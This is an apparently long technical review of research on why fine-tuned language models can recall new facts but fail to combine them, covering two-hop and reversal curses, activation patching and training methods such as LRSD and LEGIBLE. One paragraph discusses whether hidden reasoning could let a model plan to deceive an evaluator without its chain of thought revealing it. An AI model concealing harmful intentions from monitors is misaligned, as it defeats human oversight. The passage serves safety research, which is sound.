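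Some of the failures on the chaining questions may also come from ambiguity in the questions. Many proteins are expressed in the embryo, so a question about "the genes or proteins" expressed there is less clear than one about someone's country of citizenship. But Shi found a large gap with much less ambiguous relations, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### The delay between learning and using

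Dai and colleagues also measured how long a model takes to become able to use a fact. They call this delay the time lag:

time lag = passes needed to answer the question reliably − passes needed to recall all the facts behind it

"Reliably" means that the model answers correctly after each of ten consecutive passes. The lag runs from the pass at which the model can recall the facts to the first of those ten. To measure it, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each test question. They trained each copy for 30 passes on only the facts that the question needed, plus the distracting facts for intersection questions.

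Four models trained with LoRA needed 10 or 11 passes to recall the facts behind a chaining question. Learning to answer the question itself took another 5 or 6 passes on average, excluding the majority of runs, which never succeeded. By the end of training, the models answered only 30–33% of the chaining questions correctly.

These scores are higher than the ones in the table, probably because each model had only a few facts to learn and because the scoring was more lenient, counting any answer that contained the correct one.

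When the researchers trained all the weights instead of adapters, the models could recall the facts after only two or three passes. The two Qwen models then reached about 60% on chaining, but the two Llama models stayed at about 30%. On intersection questions, all four models ended at about 90% with either kind of training. Full training made the lag on these questions longer, at 6 to 12 passes instead of 3 or fewer, so a model that learns to state a fact faster may not learn to use it sooner.

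### The two-hop curse

Models most clearly fail to combine two facts when both are new. For *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 chains of two facts about fictional people. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data stated the two facts in separate documents, each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once directly and once with the intermediate step written out, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then asked the two-hop question about the other 243 chains, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

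All four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, were at chance level when they had to answer directly. For the two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers could also measure the loss on the correct city. It was almost the same as the loss on a random city from the test set, so these two models showed no sign of favouring the right answer.

Balesni and colleagues called this complete failure the two-hop curse, after the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" can't answer questions that run from B to A. They suggested that the two-hop curse might be a fundamental limitation of language models. But in their own experiments, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts were in its prompt, mixed with facts about ten other chains. It could also answer some when the two facts had appeared next to each other in the same training document.

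The result for shared documents is difficult to interpret. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in the same document, a model may learn to associate the two names directly, without using Hay. When a reader raised this objection in a forum discussion of the paper, one of the researchers agreed that success in this setting probably shouldn't count as true reasoning. The results also varied between runs. With facts about three other chains placed between the two relevant ones, the paper reports an accuracy of about 5%, but the reader reran the experiment with a different random seed and got about 25%.

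The later version of the paper, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, adds a more important exception. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B new facts that linked fictional people to real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions, such as when Nadia's favourite programming language was released, which combine a new fact with one the model might already have learned. The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones. Without a chain of thought, it correctly answered an average of roughly 20% of the two-hop questions across 17 sets of facts.

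No document could have connected these invented people with the final answers, so association can't explain the success. The researchers concluded that language models can do two-hop reasoning without writing out the steps, and dropped the word "curse" from the title. But the ability is weak. If the model had combined its facts perfectly, it would have scored about 65%. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers called the ability unreliable. When Shi reran a version of this test, Llama 3 8B answered 17% of the questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 11%. Both scored about 66% when the question named the real thing directly.

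Balesni and colleagues say they have no good explanation for why one familiar fact helps so much. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* reports that models combine facts reliably when the second hop follows the pattern of their training data, and always fail when it doesn't. That would fit the results, because a well-known fact about Scala has probably appeared in many contexts, including as the second hop in a longer chain, while the birthplace of an invented person has appeared only in answers to one question.

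The same uncertainty affects tests on real facts. In the 2024 version of the paper, Llama 3.1 405B scored zero on about half of the question categories when it had to answer directly, even though the test counted only questions for which it knew both facts. It did well on some other categories, perhaps because it could combine the facts, or perhaps because its training data often mentioned them together.

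### What a chain of thought adds

In principle, a chain of thought should solve the problem. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to recall a fact about Hay. Experiments in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* suggest that a model must in effect learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can use a chain of thought.

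In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, a chain of thought raised the models' accuracy from chance to a high level. In Dai and colleagues' experiments, it helped much less with chaining and made those models worse at intersection.

| Model | Chaining, direct | Chaining, chain of thought | Intersection, direct | Intersection, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 7.8% | 13.2% | 79.3% | 24.3% |
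| Qwen-2.5-3B | 11.4% | 28.8% | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.4% | 39.0% | 77.4% | 39.8% |

The benefit for chaining grew with model size, but even the 7-billion-parameter model failed on most of the questions, though it could recall 99.6% of the facts when asked for them one at a time.

The main difference between the two experiments is probably practice at reasoning with facts. Balesni and colleagues' training data included worked answers for 450 chains, and their test prompts contained 20 more examples. When they removed the worked answers from the training data, Llama 3 8B still recalled the individual facts, but its accuracy with a chain of thought fell considerably. Dai and colleagues trained their models only to give short answers to direct questions, then asked them to reason in two steps. A model trained this way may state a new fact when asked a familiar question but fail to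 recall it in the middle of its own reasoning. Balesni and colleagues' data also worded each fact in 30 ways, which may have made the facts easier to recall in a new context.

The large drop on intersection questions may be partly an artefact of the test. Dai and colleagues counted any reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong and limited replies to 64 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. Models trained for 50 passes to give very short answers may have struggled with this format. A chain of thought also has less to add, because the model can usually answer an intersection question by repeating a memorised answer. Writing out two steps gives it more chances to make a mistake.

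### Larger models

Among the model sizes researchers have tested, larger models are only slightly better at using new facts directly. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters scored between 10% and 18% on Dai and colleagues' biomedical chaining questions. The number of facts made little difference either. When the researchers taught Qwen-2.5-3B anywhere from 100 to 10,000 facts, its chaining accuracy stayed between 8% and 18%. With 10 facts, it got 2 of 5 questions right, but five questions are too few to mean much.

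Shi compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that the larger one did modestly better. After plain fine-tuning, accuracy on questions where the new fact was a bridge was 30% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger. Accuracy on the same chains with the original facts also rose, from 54% to 61%. The larger model was better at combining facts in general, but the gap between original and new facts barely shrank, from 24 to 23 percentage points.

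GPT-4o is the most capable model in these fine-tuning experiments, but its direct answers were no better than chance when both facts were new. When both models used a chain of thought, it also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Balesni and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was responsible, since other researchers had found that GPT-4o generalised worse than GPT-4o-mini from facts learned through the service. Outside researchers can't inspect the model's weights or control exactly how OpenAI trains it, so a poor result may be due more to the service than to the model.

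None of these experiments taught new facts to a frontier model from 2026. The later version of Balesni and colleagues' paper tested 19 commercial and open models on real facts, but it left out reasoning models because researchers can't always stop them from producing a chain of thought. In ordinary use, today's models usually reason at length before they answer, so scores for direct answers are a poor guide to their performance. It matters more whether they bring up a newly learned fact in that reasoning when nobody has asked for it. The two-hop tests don't measure this, because each question indicates which facts to look up.

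Whether a model can combine facts without writing out the steps still matters for safety. If it can't, people who read its chain of thought have a better chance of noticing a harmful plan. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* warns against relying on the two-hop results for reassurance, because a model working out how to deceive an evaluator may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where models combine them much more easily. The researchers recommend instead giving AI agents harmful tasks and checking whether they can complete them without revealing their intentions in writing.

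## Where inside the network does the use of a new fact break down?

When a model can state a new fact but can't use it, the fact must be somewhere in its weights. Perhaps the fact doesn't reach the layers that need it, or reaches them in a form they can't use. Researchers test such explanations with activation patching, which means replacing a hidden state partway through a calculation to see how the answer changes. Meng and colleagues used a version of it to find the weights that ROME edits.

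Patching experiments suggest that models often hold more of the necessary information than their answers show. The type of failure seems to depend on whether one or both of the facts in a question are new.

### A two-hop question, layer by layer

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied how six open models complete phrases such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The researchers removed phrases that a model could complete correctly from only part of the wording, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because the model might be relying on a simple association.

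To find out what a hidden state represents, they copied it into a separate prompt and let the model continue. The prompt lists several names, each with a short description, and ends with a placeholder. If the copied vector represents John Lennon, the model goes on to describe him. This method is called Patchscopes, and it revealed a typical sequence:

1. In the early layers, the vector at the word "Imagine" comes to represent John Lennon.
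2. In the middle layers, information about Lennon moves to the last token of the phrase.
3. In later layers, the vector at that last token comes to represent Yoko Ono.

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 12 when it could recall both facts but failed to combine them. Biran and colleagues suggest that by the time the model has identified Lennon in these failures, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his wife. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the correct answers.

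Biran and colleagues tested the idea by taking a vector from a later layer, putting it back at the same token in an earlier layer and letting the calculation continue from there. This "back-patching" gives the model another pass through layers that may hold the missing fact. For 32–66% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and the token, back-patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. They point out that this isn't a practical way to answer questions, because only some pairs work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

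The models learned all these facts in their original training, so the experiment helps explain why models combine even familiar facts only about half the time, but not why they do worse with new ones.

### A second copy in the upper layers

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The facts gave each of 2,000 entities 20 random links to others. The training data stated every fact separately. It also included two-hop examples, which chain two facts together, but 5% of the facts never appeared in one.

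The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it correctly answered at most 9% of new combinations of facts from the 95% group. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on these combinations rose to almost 100%, a late improvement known as grokking. Accuracy on combinations of facts from the other 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

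In the trained network, the lower layers retrieved the bridge entity by layer 5, and the upper layers then retrieved the answer. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't retrieve a fact stored only in the lower layers. A fact used as the second hop needs another copy in the upper layers, and training creates that copy only for facts that have been used as a second hop before. This agrees with the finding that a model must in effect learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly.

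The same kind of network did not have this problem with comparisons, such as which of two people is younger. It learned to compare even people whose ages had appeared in training only in separate statements. The lower layers can look up both ages in parallel, so the network needs to store each age only once. Parallel lookup may also help with intersection questions, where neither lookup depends on the other's result.

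*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* uses ROME to write facts into different layers of GPT-J, a model trained on ordinary text, then tests the model on both recall and two-hop questions.

| Edited layers | Recall, fact used in first hop | Two-hop score | Recall, fact used in second hop | Two-hop score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
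| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Poor recall could explain why late edits work badly for the first hop, but it can't explain the second-hop results, where the model recalled the fact much less often after a late edit yet used it more often.

Writing the fact into six layers raised the second-hop score to 39.8%, but some of that gain may come from a bias towards the newly edited word, which is the answer to these questions. The six edits also made GPT-J much less accurate on other facts. Its accuracy on the unedited first hop was 50%, compared with 75% after a single edit at layer 5. On CounterFact, the score for neighbouring facts fell from 76% to 17%.

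### Why direct questions don't train the upper layers

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeats the experiment with invented facts. The network failed only when a fact it had seen in isolation came second in the chain.

The researchers attribute this to how the network learns to answer direct questions. The lower layers find the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. For direct questions, a linear formula could predict the final hidden state from the one at layer 5 almost perfectly. The formula worked much less well for two-hop questions, because the upper layers still had to look up a fact. Training on direct questions therefore teaches the upper layers to name an entity, but not to look up facts about it.

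Two repairs support this explanation. First, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the neglected facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this extra training contained no two-hop examples. Second, they built a network that runs the same four layers twice, so both hops can use whatever the layers learn about looking up a fact. That network succeeded on every kind of two-hop question in the test. Wang and colleagues had also found that sharing weights between layers helped.

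A simpler fix is to add training examples that map an entity to itself, equivalent to "Japan is Japan". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that small networks failed completely on chains of neglected facts without these examples and recovered the ability with them. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a version of this result for a simplified network. Training on the extra examples aligns the vector for an entity as the answer to one fact with the vector for the same entity as the subject of another. Without them, the two vectors stay nearly at right angles, and the network can't get from one fact to the next.

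*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the content of the training data. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training data also included two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. With the best of nine ways of writing these statements, GPT-2 correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from this group whom it had not seen in fine-tuning. For everyone else, the score was 1–2% whatever the researchers tried, even when the model correctly answered 97% of direct questions about the same people.

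Karmim and colleagues conclude that models learn associations about particular people instead of a general procedure for combining facts. But we would expect the same result if the upper layers lacked a copy of any fact that had never served as a second hop. The researchers didn't look inside the network, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

### Self-patching

Dai and colleagues looked for the breakdown in larger models that they had fine-tuned on new biomedical and academic facts. Their method, self-patching, extends back-patching to every pair of layers:

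1. Take a two-hop question, such as which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo, and find the tokens of the entity it starts from, here "embryo".
2. Run the question through the model and save the hidden states of those tokens at one layer, the source.
3. Run the same question again. At another layer, the target, replace the hidden states of those tokens with the saved ones, then let the later layers continue as usual.
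4. Record how much closer the model comes to the right answer than it did without the change.
5. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

The results form a square map with one cell for each pair of source and target layers. On the diagonal, the source and the target are the same layer, so the patch changes nothing and the cell shows how the model normally performs. A success off the diagonal means the vector from the source layer would have been useful at the target layer.

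Dai and colleagues drew these maps repeatedly as a model learned the facts behind a single question. Before the model could recall the facts, no patch helped. Around the time it could, patches began to work in some cells away from the diagonal, and the area where they worked grew as training continued. In successful runs, this area reached the diagonal, and the model could then answer without a patch. In failed runs, the area stopped growing before it got there, probably because the model's loss on the memorised facts had become too small to change the weights much.

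In 73% of 26 successful runs with Llama-3.1-8B and 63% of 43 with Qwen-2.5-7B, at least one patch let the model answer the question at the point when it first recalled the facts. Without a patch, the models could answer at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs.

After Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on 1,000 facts, patching raised its accuracy on the biomedical chaining questions from 12.4% to 50.4%. Patching at least doubled accuracy for all six models in both subject areas.

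The 50.4% is an upper bound. A question counts as recovered if any pair of layers gives the right answer, and Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each question gets 784 attempts. The right pair can differ between questions, and choosing it requires already knowing the answer.

The researchers ran several controls to check that the patches were supplying the right information:

- **An unrelated vector.** When they inserted the vector of an entity from another question, accuracy rose only to 19.4%. This comparison isn't quite fair, because they moved these vectors only between matching layers, which gives 28 attempts per question instead of 784.
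- **Other positions.** In about 500 runs where Qwen-2.5-7B had learned the facts but never managed the question, patching the starting entity worked 64% of the time. Patching a random token worked 14% of the time, and patching the last token 40%.
- **Another prompt.** With Qwen-2.5-3B, they took the vector from the direct question about the first fact instead of from the two-hop question. Largely the same pairs of layers worked, with a correlation of 0.80 across pairs, so the useful vector seems to form whenever the model processes the entity.

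The most useful vectors came from two groups of layers, one early and one late, and they worked best when moved to the middle of the network. The late group fits the idea of hopping too late, but the early group doesn't. Moving an early vector forward skips several layers of processing, which shouldn't help if the only problem is too few remaining layers. Dai and colleagues conclude that the model has the information, but not in the layers where the calculation needs it, a problem they call knowledge–circuit misalignment.

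### A training loss based on the maps

If useful vectors sit in the late layers and the calculation needs them in the middle, training could try to make the middle layers resemble the late ones. Dai and colleagues call their version of this layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD). It adds a term to the usual loss:

L = L_answer + λ × average of ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L_answer is the ordinary loss on the answer to a direct question. The vectors h_mid and h_late are the starting entity's hidden states halfway and three-quarters of the way up the network. The average is over the entity's tokens. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the extra term changes only the layers up to the middle, and λ sets the term's weight. The method uses no two-hop questions and no patching after training.

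| Model | Chaining, plain fine-tuning | Chaining, LRSD (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 15.7% |

LRSD did better than plain fine-tuning in all 12 paired runs, and recall stayed at about 98%. However, the improvement was small compared with the upper bound from patching, which was 54% for Qwen2.5-3B. On the two-hop questions, the extra term reduced the relative distance between the middle and late vectors from 0.34–0.71 before training to about 0.001. The models still failed more than 80% of these questions, so making the two layers agree fixes only a small part of the problem.

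A trial on Qwen2.5-3B also casts some doubt on the explanation. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised chaining accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it about as much, to 15.9%. If the benefit came from bringing late information down to the middle, the reverse shouldn't work as well. The reverse might work because early vectors are useful in the middle too, or because any agreement between layers makes the entity easier to use. Applying the loss to the tokens just before the entity brought no benefit, so the choice of tokens does matter.

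### A word to say and an entity to read

Shi locates the fault at a different point in the question. In "Who heads the government of the country Lena Hart is a citizen of?", the phrase "the country Lena Hart is a citizen of" describes the bridge entity. For the second hop, finding the prime minister, the model needs the hidden state at the end of that phrase to represent Japan, much as it would if the prompt had named Japan. Shi distinguishes this from what fine-tuning trains the model to do, which is to output the word "Japan" after a sentence about Hart's citizenship.

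Shi first measured where a model uses the bridge entity. Shi had the original model read the sentence "This is about Japan" and saved its hidden state at the word "Japan" in each layer. Shi then inserted that state at the end of a phrase describing the country, one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B, this helped most between layers 2 and 10 and did little in late layers. To find where the model stops using the bridge, Shi blocked later tokens from drawing on it from a given layer upwards. When the block started at layer 24 of 28, the model kept 99% of its correct answers. An entity must therefore be in place by the early or middle layers, but the model keeps using it until the late layers.

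The main test uses 213 questions in which the new fact is only a bridge and the second fact comes from the model's original training. For 154 of them, Shi recorded the hidden state at the end of the bridge phrase and measured its distance from the saved vector for the new entity:

distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the bridge phrase and e is the saved vector from the same layer. A distance of 0 means the phrase has the same effect on the hidden state as naming the entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance was 0.70 before the model learned the new fact and 0.79 afterwards. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Japan" without bringing the phrase's hidden state any closer to the vector for "Japan". The phrase's state was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in only 38% of the questions, compared with 23% before training.

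Shi then replaced the state at the bridge phrase with the saved vector for the new entity, which raised accuracy in the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B models from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the vector for an unrelated entity or the old one gave at most 20% accuracy across the three models Shi tested. In models that had learned to represent the new entity properly, putting the old one back reduced accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. These results are good evidence that the model can still look up the second fact and that the state at the bridge determines which entity it looks up.

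### LEGIBLE

Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, aims directly at the bridge phrase. The edited model writes a few short descriptions of the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". Training then pulls the hidden state at the end of each description towards the saved vector for Japan:

L_read = ‖h(description) − e(Japan)‖² / ‖e(Japan)‖²

Both vectors come from the layer where the model stops using the bridge, which is layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B. A second term, L_keep, has the same form but applies to three other people. It keeps the descriptions of their countries of citizenship close to where they were in the original model, so that they don't all turn into Japan. The full loss is:

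L = L_LM + w × (L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the ordinary loss on the sentence and its paraphrases, and Shi sets w to 3. As with LRSD, the training data contains no two-hop questions.

The table gives accuracy on the 213 bridge questions. The row for original facts shows how well the unedited model answers the same questions with the facts it already had.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
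|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, no editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| LRSD | 23% | 11% | 25% |
| AlphaEdit | 53% | 46% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

With LEGIBLE, all three models combined new facts more often than their original ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the median distance at the bridge fell to 0.16, and in every question the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 69% on the three-quarters of questions that contained none of the trained descriptions, so the wording of the descriptions doesn't explain the gain.

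An experiment with different targets is stronger evidence that the form of the fact matters. Shi pulled the bridge towards the vector the model uses to output the word "Japan" and kept everything else the same, including the layer and the weight. Accuracy on the three models was 22–23%, worse than with plain fine-tuning. It was 25–27% when the target was the vector for "Japan" as an input word. Pushing some information about Japan into the right place is therefore not enough.

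Ordinary training apparently leaves old facts in an imperfect form too, which may explain why a new fact can work better than an old one. When Shi used LEGIBLE to teach Qwen2.5-7B facts that it already knew, accuracy on chains containing them rose from 54% to 67%. Plain fine-tuning on the same sentences reduced it to 46%, so fine-tuning makes the weakness Shi describes worse.

LEGIBLE also helped when models learned several facts at once. With LEGIBLE, Llama 3 8B learned facts in sets of 20 and correctly answered 49% of Balesni and colleagues' questions about fictional people and real things, compared with 17% after plain fine-tuning.

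### What patching can and cannot prove

A successful patch shows that the layers above it can produce the right answer from the patched-in vector, but not that the model would ever produce that vector there on its own, or that it normally answers questions that way.

What a successful patch can show also depends on where the vector comes from. Shi's patch uses a vector saved from a sentence that names Japan, so it supplies the identity of the bridge entity from outside. It can show that the model can look up Japan's prime minister, but not that the model had worked out that the country was Japan. Dai and colleagues' vectors come from the same question and the same model, so they bring in no outside facts. But copying a vector from a late layer to an earlier one sends it through the layers between them a second time. This in effect gives the model more layers, so a success may be due to the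 extra processing as well as to the new location.

Trying hundreds of patches and counting only the best one inflates the score, because even a wrong vector sometimes helps. On Dai and colleagues' intersection questions, inserting an unrelated entity's vector raised Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy from 77% to 89%, more than half the improvement from the correct vector. On chaining questions, the unrelated vector gave less than a fifth of the correct vector's improvement, so the evidence there is much stronger.

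A failed patch is weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be spread over several tokens while the patch moves only one entity. Similarly, if the model doesn't describe John Lennon in a Patchscopes test, his identity may still be present in a form that the prompt doesn't bring out.

Training experiments avoid some of these problems. LRSD and LEGIBLE use layers chosen in advance, and the trained models answer new questions without help. If a change in training improves the answers, that supports the explanation behind the change in a way patching alone can't. The change may still work for a different reason, as the trial with layers 11 and 18 suggests.

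### Which known facts support new learning

How a model stores a fact also seems to affect what the model can learn next. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) calls a known fact "active" if the model can build on it when learning something new, and "inert" if the model can only recall it. Whether a fact is active can depend on the task.

To measure this, they made new facts out of old ones by replacing the answers with arbitrary words. Suppose the model knows which continent various places are on. The researchers replace "Europe" with "crab" and "Asia" with "zebra", then fine-tune the model on statements such as "The emblem of Paris in a certain novel is the crab", without mentioning continents or the rule behind the emblems. If the model then says that Munich's emblem is also the crab, it must have used something it already knew about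 Paris and Munich.

Before this fine-tuning, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a place's continent from the model's hidden state at its name. They scored the probe on places it hadn't seen, then subtracted the score for always guessing the most common continent. A high result means a simple classifier can already separate the model's hidden states for European places from those for Asian ones.

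They did this for 70 kinds of fact in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's score strongly predicted how well the new facts carried over to other subjects, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The model's recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's score still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of web text. In one model, they replaced the animals with 13 other categories of word, which made almost no difference.

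The model's mistakes also matched the probe's answers more often than they matched the original model's answers. If the model assigned the zebra to Munich, the researchers translated this back to "Asia" and checked which method had ranked Asia highly for Munich. The probe's top three answers included 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the subjects. For the original model's top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

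These are correlations, since Mehri and Schütze didn't test what happens when they change how a model represents a fact. The task also suits the probe, because if European places already form a distinct group, fine-tuning only has to attach the word "crab" to that group, which is much simpler than following a chain of facts. Still, the result agrees with Shi's that a model's ability to state a fact is a poor guide to whether its hidden states carry that fact in a form it can use.

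### How the explanations fit together

The explanations differ partly because the researchers studied different chains. To find the prime minister of Lena Hart's country, a model has to represent the country as Japan early enough to look up Japan's prime minister in the remaining layers. In Shi's questions, the fact about the prime minister is old, so the upper layers are likely to hold it. Only the bridge needs repair, and repairing it works well. In the experiments with small networks, the bridge forms correctly, but the upper layers have never had to look up the next fact. In Dai and colleagues' chaining questions, both facts are new, so a model could fail at either step. This may be why patching the starting entity leaves about half of the biomedical questions unanswered.

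Damage to old knowledge could also help to explain why LRSD improved on plain fine-tuning in Dai and colleagues' tests but did worse in Shi's. Dai's models learned 1,000 new facts together, and the questions depended only on those facts. Shi's models learned one false fact at a time, and each question also depended on something the model had known before. Such damage would therefore lower scores more in Shi's test. There, Qwen2.5-7B kept 55% of the unrelated facts it had known after LRSD, compared with 83% after plain fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B kept only 7% after LRSD, so its score of 11% on the bridge questions is weak evidence of how well it can combine facts. Dai and colleagues checked that their models could still recall the new facts, but didn't report testing unrelated ones.

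The training could account for some of this damage. When a model learns 1,000 facts, the extra loss has to suit many different entities. When it learns one fact from 40 passes through a few sentences, nothing in the training data stops the extra loss from distorting the middle layers for everything else. Shi also applied the standard LRSD settings to larger models, though Dai and colleagues had chosen those settings in a trial on Qwen2.5-3B.

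The two losses also have different targets. LRSD makes the vector for Lena Hart resemble a later version of itself, which after fine-tuning may mostly help the model to say "Japan". LEGIBLE makes the representation of the phrase for her country resemble the original model's representation of Japan. That target contains a lot of information when the entity is a well-known country, but almost none when it is an invented person like Hay, whose birthplace is also a new fact. Shi's bridge questions all end in a fact from original training, so they don't show whether LEGIBLE would help when both facts are new.

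## Why does training on a fact not teach what follows from it?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make each next word in the training text more probable. The consequences of a fact are usually stated in other sentences, which the training text doesn't contain. The model learns them only if the changes that help it state the fact also make those sentences more probable. This doesn't happen in a model small enough to work out by hand.

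### One weight for each ordered pair

Suppose a model knows only four names: Russ, Hay, Showing and Ida. It reads one name and predicts the next. Each ordered pair has its own weight, so w(Russ, Hay), the score for "Hay" after "Russ", is a separate number from w(Hay, Russ). The model turns scores into probabilities as a real language model does:

p(b | a) = exp w(a, b) / Σ exp w(a, c), where the sum runs over all four names c

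A developer now trains the model on "Russ → Hay", which stands for "Russ is married to Hay". The loss is:

L = −log p(Hay | Russ) = −w(Russ, Hay) + log Σ exp w(Russ, c)

Its derivatives are:

- p(Hay | Russ) − 1 for the weight w(Russ, Hay)
- p(c | Russ) for each other weight w(Russ, c)
- 0 for every weight that starts from another name, including w(Hay, Russ)

Gradient descent moves each weight in the opposite direction to its derivative. It therefore raises w(Russ, Hay), lowers the other scores after "Russ" and leaves w(Hay, Russ) unchanged. The table shows the result when all the weights start at zero and the step size is 1.

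| Steps so far | p(Hay given Russ) | Next change to w(Russ, Hay) | p(Russ given Hay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

The last column never changes, because w(Hay, Russ) does not appear in the loss. The changes in the third column shrink towards zero, because each one equals 1 − p(Hay | Russ). Once the model has memorised the fact, training on it has almost no further effect. Weights are less separate in a real network, so training on a fact might also slowly help the model learn a consequence, but that improvement would stop too. This fits Dai and colleagues' failed runs, in which progress stalled after the model had memorised the facts.

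The same calculation applies to chains of facts. Suppose the developer also trains the model for ten steps on "Hay → Showing", meaning that Hay was born in Showing. Going straight from Russ to Showing requires a high w(Russ, Showing), but training on "Russ → Hay" has lowered that weight, and the probability of "Showing" after "Russ" has dropped from 0.25 to about 0.03. If the model can write down the intermediate name, it produces "Hay" and then "Showing" with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. A chain of thought helps because it uses only the weights that training has raised.

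### The reversal curse

Real models fail to reverse facts in much the same way. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts, and after it in another set of 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. A third set gave its facts in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such statements can be reversed.

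The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results on new questions:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The lower score of 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, which required an exact match, and descriptions are harder to match exactly than names. When the researchers gave the model a description that had followed a name in training, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model showed no sign of partial learning.

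Berglund and colleagues tried to eliminate the effect by varying the training settings and model size, using Llama models as well as GPT-3, and increasing the training data to 40,000 documents, but it persisted. When they instead put a statement in the prompt and asked for its reverse, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters was right at least 96% of the time.

They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which gave the researchers 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When given the parent's name from one of these pairs, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid questions about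 private individuals. Llama models that were not trained to avoid such questions had the same difficulty.

Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 may well have read about Tom Cruise's mother in both orders, but more data doesn't solve the problem for every fact. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the failure persists in models trained on trillions of tokens, because a large share of facts are rare even in that much text.

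### From the toy model to a transformer

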